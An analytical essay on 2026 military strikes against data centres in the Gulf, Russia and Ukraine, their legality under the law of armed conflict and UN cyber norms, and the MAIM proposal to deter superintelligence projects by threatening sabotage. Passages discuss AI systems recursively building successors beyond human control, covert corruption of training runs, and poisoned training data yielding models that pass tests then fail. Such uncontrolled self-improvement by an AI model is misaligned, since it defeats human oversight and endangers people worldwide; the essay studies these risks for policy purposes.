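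Many sites are mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that some facilities, including two that Ukraine struck in October, both host everyday cloud services and train AI. Operators can also switch chips from training a model to running it for customers. Disrupting a mixed site would probably interrupt a public service, even if the attacker did not intend to, so mixed sites have a stronger claim to the norm's protection than pure training sites.

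### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several neighbouring states. Its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, dates the strikes to 1 March, while *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates them to 2 March. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone apparently struck nearby.

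The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. The group also cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. If those reports are correct, both sides attacked data centres, although the attacks on Amazon's drew far more attention.

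Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", kept apart so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon told customers in mid-September that it could not restore anything they had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. The same was true of anything they had kept only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there extended across several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

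Using separate buildings in one country thus gave poor protection against an enemy that could hit several of them, while keeping copies abroad worked well. An AI developer can likewise save a half-trained model by copying it to another country, but would have to find enough chips elsewhere to continue training.

The damage may also have affected plans for new sites. Iran had explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and by September the project was reportedly under review.

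### Russia and Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russia struck first. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Two days later, Russian forces damaged a data centre belonging to the company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. On 26 September they hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, and several television channels lost their broadcasts, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies.

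Ukraine then attacked Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that data centres had not previously been part of Ukraine's air campaign. Within four days, drones hit three of the company's sites, which had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts.

| Date | Site | Effect | Yandex AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
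| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire, complete shutdown | Two |
| 9 October | Kaluga region | Part of the infrastructure disabled | None reported |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One |

Connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal after the first strike, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, which Antoniuk cites in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Russians had trouble making payments, booking taxis and reading email, and in some homes the company's voice assistant stopped working. The Vladimir strike also left 5,000 residents without electricity. Yandex arranged for competing cloud companies to take in its customers, and changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. It did not disclose whether the supercomputers had survived.

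By 23 October, Ukrainian drones had also hit a data centre of the state-controlled bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Experts told Euronews that rebuilding could take months or years.

### What governments said

Each attacker gave a reason. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that Amazon's sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Russia's Defence Ministry said that two of the data centres it hit in Kyiv had supplied fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces, and that the forces were now on an involuntary "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). President Zelensky called the first Yandex strike a response in kind, saying, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details" (quoted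 in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026)).

Two weeks after the Defence Ministry's statement, Rodion Miroshnik, a Russian Foreign Ministry envoy, said that Russia's own data centres were civilian infrastructure because they provided communications and services to residents, and that Ukraine's strikes on them could count as terrorism, according to Lenta.ru's *Атаки ВСУ на российские дата-центры назвали террористическими* (2026). The Ukrainian sites had also served households and television viewers. The two ministries' positions differ but are compatible if the Ukrainian army used the Kyiv sites and the Russian army did not use Yandex's. Russia would have to establish both facts.

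None of these statements cited norm 13(f) or any other UN cyber norm. Norm 13(f) concerns ICT activity, which does not include a drone strike on a data centre, so the omission is not evidence that governments have given up on the norm. Miroshnik's phrase "civilian infrastructure" belongs to the law of armed conflict, which is the main body of law for all these strikes.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

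The law of armed conflict governs how the parties to a war fight, and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. It classes every object as either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective, which an army may attack subject to further conditions. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

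Just Security's analysis applies this test to Amazon's sites. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon is not enough to make its data centres lawful targets, because the particular building has to serve the military. As of March, no public evidence showed that any army used the buildings Iran hit. The United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on military premises, so it probably did not store sensitive data at these sites. It could more plausibly have run AI tools there, since computers close to the fighting respond faster. The strikes were illegal if no army was using the sites or was almost certain to use them later.

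Iranian state television said that the Guards had carried out the attacks to identify what role the centres played in the enemy's operations. This did not help Iran's case, because an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

Under this test, past AI training alone does not make a site a military objective. Suppose a company trained a model last year that an army now uses to choose targets, and the model runs on the army's own computers. Destroying the company's training site would not weaken the army today. But if the company is training the army's next model there, or has agreed to, the site becomes a target because of its current or future use. An enemy would need good intelligence to tell these cases apart, since the building and its power consumption would look much the same. If Sber's data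 centre was still under construction, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports, Ukraine could have attacked it only on the basis of its future use.

Most large data centres have many customers, so the harder cases are dual-use sites that serve both an army and civilians. The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms may now have the same legal status as bomb and warplane factories, but this is true only of those that an army uses. Even one military customer can be enough to make the whole building a military objective.

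Under the rule of proportionality, the attacker must then refrain from attacking if it expects harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The United States and Israel hold that once an indivisible building is a military objective, its civilian parts do not count in this calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that they do. If an army planned to burn a thousand civilian servers to destroy ten military ones, the ICRC's view would require it to weigh the loss of the civilian servers, at least where it could identify them, while the American view would not.

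Even on the ICRC's view, much of what people lost in 2026 might not count as harm. Inconvenience does not, so a day without a banking app would count only if it led to something physical, such as severe hunger. The failure of a hospital's systems would count if it injured patients and the attacker could have foreseen that. Such effects are hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services a given data centre hosts.

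Backups complicate the assessment of military advantage. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* says that the existence of copies elsewhere does not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite advantage. Just Security agrees that a site with backups can still be a military objective, but says that destroying it brings a smaller advantage, so less civilian harm is acceptable. An army that stores its data in several places therefore gives the civilians who share its data centres a little more legal protection.

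In the ICRC's view, the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to use a cyberattack instead of drones if the cyberattack could cut off an army's access to its files and spare the civilian servers. Such an operation would not breach norm 13(f) on the narrow reading, because it would be lawful. States disagree about whether the law protects data as an "object" if an operation only deletes or corrupts it (UNIDIR, 2026).

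Defenders also have duties, and should take feasible steps to keep military data away from civilian data, or at least from hospital and banking systems. South Korea, for example, runs a separate defence data centre, so a North Korean attack on the centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war begins.

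Russia's argument about Kyiv relies on a valid legal ground, since supplying troops with internet access is a military use. However, the ministry's claim does not prove that use, and Russia would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. Zelensky's argument is legally weaker. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so earlier Russian strikes could not by themselves make Yandex's sites lawful targets. The sites may still have been lawful targets if the Russian military relied on them, but Zelensky did not say that it did in the quoted remarks.

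### From open war to covert sabotage

The strikes show that governments at war will attack commercial data centres, including some that hold AI supercomputers, and that the owners cannot easily protect or replace them. But the strikes are much weaker evidence about how states would react to covert sabotage in peacetime.

In war, an attacker can defend destroying a data centre by showing that the centre was a military objective and that the harm to civilians was not excessive. That defence is not available in peacetime, when sending drones against another country's data centre would plainly be a use of force. A government could therefore accept the Yandex strikes as lawful acts of war without accepting that anyone may wreck a rival's computers in peacetime.

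Iran cited military support and Ukraine cited retaliation, and neither said it wanted to slow a rival's AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is so far behind, though they will probably set Russia back further. Yandex's supercomputers use American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Other governments would have far more at stake if somebody struck a leading American or Chinese training site, so their reaction to Yandex's losses is a poor guide to how they would respond.

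It is also hard to infer anything from other governments' silence about the data centres. When Zelensky confirmed the first Yandex strike, he also spoke about a Russian attack on Pryluky that had killed 29 people and one on Kramatorsk that had killed more than 30. A government that condemned those attacks without mentioning the data centres may have thought the deaths more urgent.

Secrecy is another difference. Iran and Ukraine acknowledged their strikes, so their opponents knew whom to blame and lawyers could examine their justification. The victims of Fast16 had no known attacker to blame and no justification to examine. Amazon's customers knew within hours that something was wrong, but if someone secretly corrupted a training run, the developer might conclude that its own method had failed.

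Iran's threats in October come closer to peacetime pressure than the strikes do, although the war had not formally ended. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran could attack data centres, AI facilities and cables across the Gulf if heavy fighting resumed. On 21 October, a Revolutionary Guards official said that Iran could target seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports that two security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables and would try to prevent repairs.

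Cutting the cables in the strait would do limited damage worldwide, because less than one per cent of international bandwidth passes through it. The threat to data centres is probably more serious for the Gulf states, which have invested heavily in becoming AI hubs. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to fear for these investments and to press President Trump not to restart the war. Iran is thus threatening AI facilities to prevent an attack on itself, whereas a state following MAIM would threaten them to stop the AI project inside.

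## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that a state will not try to seize dominance through AI if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They meant it both as a prediction of what governments will do and as advice on making the outcome more stable.

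### Why a state would choose sabotage

The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort from an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

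The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then grow until rivals could not catch up. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

A rival that expects this could accept defeat, race to finish first, go to war or damage the project. Damaging it looks like the easiest way to avoid defeat, because advanced AI depends on huge, expensive sites that are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that one American site draws an estimated 751 megawatts, more than six times the combined capacity of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in October 2026.

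Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the options as an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on the project. It may then covertly degrade the work, which they liken to Stuxnet, or launch open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on the buildings come near the top. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, also lists nuclear attack and the assassination of researchers, a tactic already used against Iran's nuclear programme.

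The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The proposal borrows the idea that two rivals may be safer if each can badly hurt the other. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages its rival's AI project before the rival finishes it, rather than retaliating after an attack as under MAD, and the damage itself prevents what the state fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

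Hendrycks and Khoja expect that without agreed rules, fear would lead to hasty attacks. They therefore want governments to explain in advance what would provoke which response, and to keep discussing their red lines. They also want governments to develop ways to inspect one another's data centres, and to avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals see the fortification as a threat. The original proposal adds that data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

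### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. The attacker wins a prize V if the strike disarms the enemy, which has probability π. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers the destruction of a nuclear war, D. It also pays a fixed cost, I, in either case. The strike breaks even when

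V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. The prize has to be worth 102 if the chance of disarming the enemy is even, and 910 if it is one in ten. Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, therefore make attacking pointless for almost any prize.

The loser of an AI race would have no equivalent of the nuclear forces that survive a first strike. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, the follower is ruined too. Retaliation afterwards would come too late to deter anyone. This weakens the analogy with MAD more than it weakens MAIM, because a state following MAIM would sabotage the leader's project earlier, though it would get no second chance if it waited too long.

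In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, such as a clear red line, visible launches and a known attacker. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are judging a policy of prevention by the standards of retaliation, and that prevention needs neither a guaranteed counterattack nor a known attacker. This answers part of the list, but a saboteur still has to know when to act and whether the damage will last.

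### Red lines and false alarms

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney expect a "salami slicing problem", in which a developer takes many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line because, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

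The example is of limited help. A threat to punish a national blackout can leave the details open because everybody would recognise one, but the automation of research has no such obvious moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. To enforce this red line, a rival would have to decide how much human involvement still counts as human research, and find out how much there is inside a foreign company.

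*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the proposal's description of the strategic problem but considers MAIM as written unlikely to be effective or stable. It argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, also warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, if so, inspections could support an earlier red line. That is sensible, but the inspections would have to be in place before the threat could work.

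Poor visibility also makes mistakes likely. Satellites can find a data centre, but the chips inside do not show how good the developer's methods are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. The essay also describes a possible false alarm, in which China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and Washington concludes that China is close to superintelligence. Closer spying might correct the error, but it could also be used to steal the technology, so the target would have reason to resist it.

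Such uncertainty could push both sides to strike early, because a government that expects its rival to attack on seeing a breakthrough has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. The state leading in AI may feel this pressure too. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure AI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

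Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame the race itself, and say MAIM's rules would reduce them. They are right that governments would fear a rival's breakthrough even if nobody had invented the term MAIM. But a government that has prepared its sabotage in advance, and expects others to tolerate it, can more easily act on a false alarm. Whether MAIM makes the race safer depends on whether governments establish the inspections and talks before they prepare to attack, and they can prepare to attack without anybody's agreement.

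### Backups, dispersed computing and recovery

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. A developer could restore a half-trained model from backups. Wildeford and Delaney add that it could rebuild a ruined site, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures take money and time, which slows the developer down. If a state ignores repeated warnings and fortifies its project, its rivals also learn something about its intentions.

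Rapid growth makes recovery easier. Suppose a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of them. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country regains its old stock in about 11 months. After three years it has 7.1 times the original stock, compared with 8 times without the attack. Quantitative modelling of physical strikes on American and Chinese computing similarly found that attacks in the last year before superintelligence never caused delays of more than three years, even in the most destructive scenarios. The defender could also recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer. Such a delay might be useful for negotiations or safety research, but it would not permanently deny either country the technology.

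In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if rivals sabotaged the project. It may as well continue, since the sabotage might fail.

The best answer is Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion to threaten only especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own. A developer could give up those methods and still train and sell useful AI, but would risk losing that business too if it continued using them. This makes compliance more attractive, though rivals must be able to tell the dangerous work from the rest, which again depends on how much of the project they can see.

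RAND researchers have since developed an alternative based on withstanding sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Supporters of sabotage threats and supporters of resilience disagree about how a rival would react to a well-protected AI project. If a lead in AI brings large advantages that the rival could tolerate, protection is stabilising because it makes an attack pointless. If the lead would be decisive, protection may convince the rival that it has to attack before the defences are finished. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the lead would be decisive, partly because China could probably steal American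 models, and partly because nuclear forces could be protected well enough to survive.

### The victim's response

An attack on a nuclear power's most valuable technology could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expected this, it would ignore China's threats of sabotage.

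Hendrycks and Khoja state that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but this concerns retaliation by the saboteur, not the victim, so it does not answer this objection. Their better answer is an escalation ladder, in which a state begins with mild interference to show resolve and leave time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. That might work if the victim interprets the interference as a limited warning rather than the start of something worse.

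Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

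0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney's final figure of 25 per cent is the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more and the United States also backs down, though he describes it as the chance of the delay alone. By his own definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce the delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. On these figures, if China did cause a delay that long, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the United States would refuse to back down. The three estimates are rough judgements, and raising or lowering them all by ten percentage points changes the final figure to 39 or 15 per cent.

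### How far Natanz is a precedent

Stuxnet is a good test of Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran.

Stuxnet's attackers knew their target well. They had probably rehearsed on a working cascade of centrifuges, and they could judge their results from the centrifuge counts that inspectors published. An AI developer's methods change much faster than the equipment in a centrifuge hall, and no inspector reports on them. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope verification will provide this information, but Iran complained in 2012 that inspection reports helped saboteurs. A state with a leading AI project would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

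Stuxnet also took more than a year to prepare. If a recursion might last only months, a saboteur could not wait for it to begin before preparing an attack. It would need hidden access to the rival's sites years earlier, like the access the United States accuses China of having to American utilities. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to prepare attacks on AI data centres, and say they need little excuse to do so. But a government that discovers such access cannot easily tell whether it is a precaution or a sign of an imminent attack.

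Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's production of enriched uranium by a couple of months at most. The same delay could matter more in an AI race. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, so a two-month delay would have erased a third of the American lead. But to hold a rival back for years, a saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly against a developer that was now looking for sabotage.

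Stuxnet did not deter Iran either, which went on enriching uranium. It was hardly designed to, since the attackers hid the sabotage and made no demand that Iran could have met to stop the attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who is responsible. That is true if the developer knows that sabotage is happening, but people using the software that Fast16 altered may have blamed their own designs. An operation secret enough to avoid retaliation is therefore likely to be a poor warning.

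The greatest difference is the victim's power to respond. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its suspected retaliation was against a Saudi oil company and American banks. The United States and China could do each other far more harm. Even with a weaker opponent, the confrontation escalated, and by 2026 the United States and Israel were openly at war with Iran. The war had causes besides the nuclear programme, but it counts against the idea that limited sabotage can keep the peace.

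### Sabotage that others must tolerate

For MAIM to last, governments would have to expect sabotage of certain AI projects and treat it as legitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and predict that norms will become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" superintelligence projects. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects remain far outside accepted behaviour.

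MAIM conflicts with the UN norms. Under norm 13(f), states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, and under norm 13(g) they should protect their own. MAIM's supporters want the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would serve this aim. Britain counts data centres as critical national infrastructure, so it could not easily follow norm 13(g) while keeping its largest AI projects vulnerable.

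A defender of MAIM could answer that norm 13(f) does not protect a site used only for training, or that secretly corrupting a training run breaks no rule of international law and so falls outside the norm on the narrow reading. This defence works for the mildest sabotage but is much weaker if the saboteur wrecks machines, because that may count as force.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a broader defence, that a bid for total dominance through AI could itself be considered an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". The law favours the critics, because on Roscini's reading even building a nuclear weapon does not amount to an armed attack. A defender could reply that waiting for an attack makes no sense if superintelligence would end any chance of resisting one, but that reasoning would excuse attacks on almost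 any promising military technology.

The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. A nuclear power can say that it threatens force only in response to an attack, but a state following Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would threaten to attack first. An open warning of physical strikes could therefore break the Charter even if no strike followed. Keeping the threat secret would avoid the violation, but it would not deter rivals who didn't know about it.

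The plea of necessity may suit MAIM better, because it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But it does not excuse aggression or acts that seriously damage another state's essential interests, and crippling a rival's leading AI project could easily do such damage.

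Consent would be a stronger defence. States could agree on limits to AI development and accept in advance that others may disable a project that exceeds them. Disabling the project would then be lawful within the terms of the agreement, so it would not breach norm 13(f) on the narrow reading. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to lead to enforceable agreements of this kind, but they think governments will not rush to accept inspections without strong pressure, and they expect the threat of sabotage to supply that pressure. Other states would therefore have to tolerate the threats before any agreement made them lawful.

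## Would a norm shield AI data centres or legitimise sabotage?

Under MAIM, governments would tolerate the sabotage of certain AI projects. Under a cyber norm, they could instead agree to leave AI data centres alone. Attackers who openly damaged a data centre would then probably face somewhat worse consequences, but the norm would do little to stop someone who secretly corrupts a training run. Whether it would also make sabotage seem more legitimate depends mostly on the exceptions governments write into it.

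### The case for a shield

A government that condemned an attack on an AI data centre under norm 13(f) would have to persuade others that the site was critical infrastructure and that the attack broke international law. If the attack broke no equipment, the government would also have to show that the public lost a service. Under a norm that named AI data centres and forbade any interference with their work, governments could dispute only what happened and who did it.

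That should raise the cost of being caught. An attacker weighs the benefit of sabotage, B, against the cost of exposure, C, multiplied by the chance p that the victim identifies it. The prospect of exposure deters the attacker if

p × C > B

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from the sabotage and lose 40 if exposed. The chance of exposure then has to be above 25 per cent to deter it. If a clear norm brings more states into the sanctions and raises the loss to 60, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. But if the victim has only a 2 per cent chance of tracing a hidden corruption, the loss would have to be more than 500. The norm therefore helps most against attacks that the victim can see.

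The weak point is C, because governments, not norms, impose penalties, and the penalties they have imposed since 2015 have not visibly deterred anyone. The Stimson Center advises policymakers to identify the specific behaviour they want to prevent and decide what they are willing to do about it. A norm on AI data centres would identify the behaviour, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to it.

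Supporters can also argue that a shared text makes it easier for allies to accuse an attacker together. Britain and the United States disagree with many of their partners about sovereignty in cyberspace, and a joint statement that cites an agreed norm lets them avoid the subject. However, Britain took a long time to blame Russia for the Ukrainian power cuts, probably more because it was reluctant than because it had no text to cite. The norm is therefore a modest gain that removes one excuse for delay.

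The norm would also give allies a shared basis for responding to an attack. A country whose AI companies compete with the victim's may be reluctant to help, but its ministers could cite a norm it has endorsed to justify helping. The benefit is political, since a voluntary norm adds no legal remedies.

Finally, a norm protecting data centres might slow the AI race. A developer that expects sabotage has reason to hurry, hide its work and spread it over many sites, which all alarm its rivals. If it felt safe from attack, it could spend more time on testing. The strongest objection is that states race mainly because they fear a rival's success, and a norm would take away one way to prevent it. A government that has found foreign intruders in its water utilities is also unlikely to relax because of a voluntary promise. This is the weakest part of the case for a norm unless the norm comes with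 a way to see what rivals are doing.

### The case that a norm would license sabotage

Critics can object that norm 13(f) exempts lawful activity, so a saboteur could claim that its operation was lawful. It might call the sabotage a countermeasure against a state that had failed to control a dangerous project on its territory, or plead necessity, arguing that the project posed a grave and imminent peril.

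But both pleas belong to general international law and would be available without norm 13(f). A government that used one would have to admit the operation, which saboteurs have been anxious to avoid, and would tend to confirm that sabotage needs a legal excuse. The objection has more force against a new text that set out when states may sabotage AI projects. Government lawyers could then check an operation against those conditions and approve it without making their reasoning public.

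A list of protected sites may also imply that everything else is open to attack. If the norm protected AI data centres above a certain size, an attacker might conclude that it was free to hit smaller ones, or the factories that make their chips. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that records cyberattacks on hospitals and charities, wants governments to publish the categories of infrastructure they consider critical, and argues that they can do so without condoning attacks on other categories. UN negotiators did much the same in 2021 when they stressed the protection of health care and affirmed that all critical infrastructure needs protecting.

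One sentence in the text can therefore deal with the legal inference, but it cannot stop a planner from choosing the less protected of two targets. This may matter less than it seems for AI data centres, because the obvious alternative target is their electricity supply, which nearly every country already counts as critical infrastructure.

The third objection is that a ban on visible damage would push attackers towards hidden corruption. Attackers hardly need a ban to try this, since somebody finished Fast16 ten years before the UN experts agreed on norm 13(f). The drafters could also expressly forbid the corruption of calculations, but an attacker that wanted to evade the ban while appearing to comply would still choose the method that victims are least likely to notice. The calculation above suggests that a higher penalty would make that method more attractive compared with open damage.

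Unpunished breaches are the most serious problem. The Stimson Center reports that many defence specialists see cyberspace as an area of "agreed competition", in which states accept constant hostile activity as long as it stays below armed conflict. Governments' silence over Stuxnet is weak evidence that they accept such activity, partly because no specific norm existed then. If governments adopted a norm for AI data centres and then ignored the first breach, their silence would be much stronger evidence that they accept such attacks.

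Supporters of a norm can reply that attacks also go unpunished where there is no norm, and that even a protest that takes little effort helps preserve a rule. This holds if governments do protest, but they have rarely done so on behalf of adversaries, and the AI data centres most worth attacking belong to countries that are one another's adversaries. If each government defended the norm only for its friends, attackers would learn which victims they could safely target.

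### The reckless project

A flat ban would protect careless developers as well as careful ones. Suppose a company lets its AI systems design their successors with almost no human checks, and its government declines to intervene. Another state that learned of this could protest, offer help or impose sanctions, but the ban would forbid it to disable the computers. If the developer then lost control of the systems, people in other countries would suffer the consequences.

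A defender of the ban can answer that the norm is voluntary, so a government certain of a catastrophe would break it and plead necessity afterwards, but the norm would still discourage attacks in less certain cases. This is a fair description of how states behave, but it means the norm would not restrain them in the cases that frighten people most. The argument also relies on the attacker to judge the danger correctly from outside, with poor information.

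Sabotage might also make a reckless project more dangerous. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an imagined attack in which criminals slip false records into the data used to train fraud-detection models. The models' overall performance stays within the normal range, so the operators suspect nothing until a serious incident leads investigators to the poisoned data. Similarly, a state that corrupted the training of a far more capable model in the hope of weakening it might instead get one that passed its tests and failed later in some unexpected way.

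Shutting off the cooling carries no such risk, because a stopped training run produces no model. Anyone worried about reckless AI should therefore prefer open disruption to secret corruption. A norm would push attackers towards secret corruption, because it discourages the attacks that victims can see.

### A promise that was followed by restraint

The best-known evidence that a narrow cyber norm can change behaviour comes from a deal between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Its opening words match those of norm 13(f), which experts from both countries had agreed on that summer. According to the Congressional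 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, the two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, and set up a twice-yearly dialogue to review how promptly they did so.

Chinese intrusions did fall. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, examined 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit American organisations. FireEye saw more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

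The timing weakens the case that the promise caused the decline. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By the autumn of 2015 the monthly figure was already below ten, as Lawfare noted, so there was little left for the promise to reduce. FireEye also observed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

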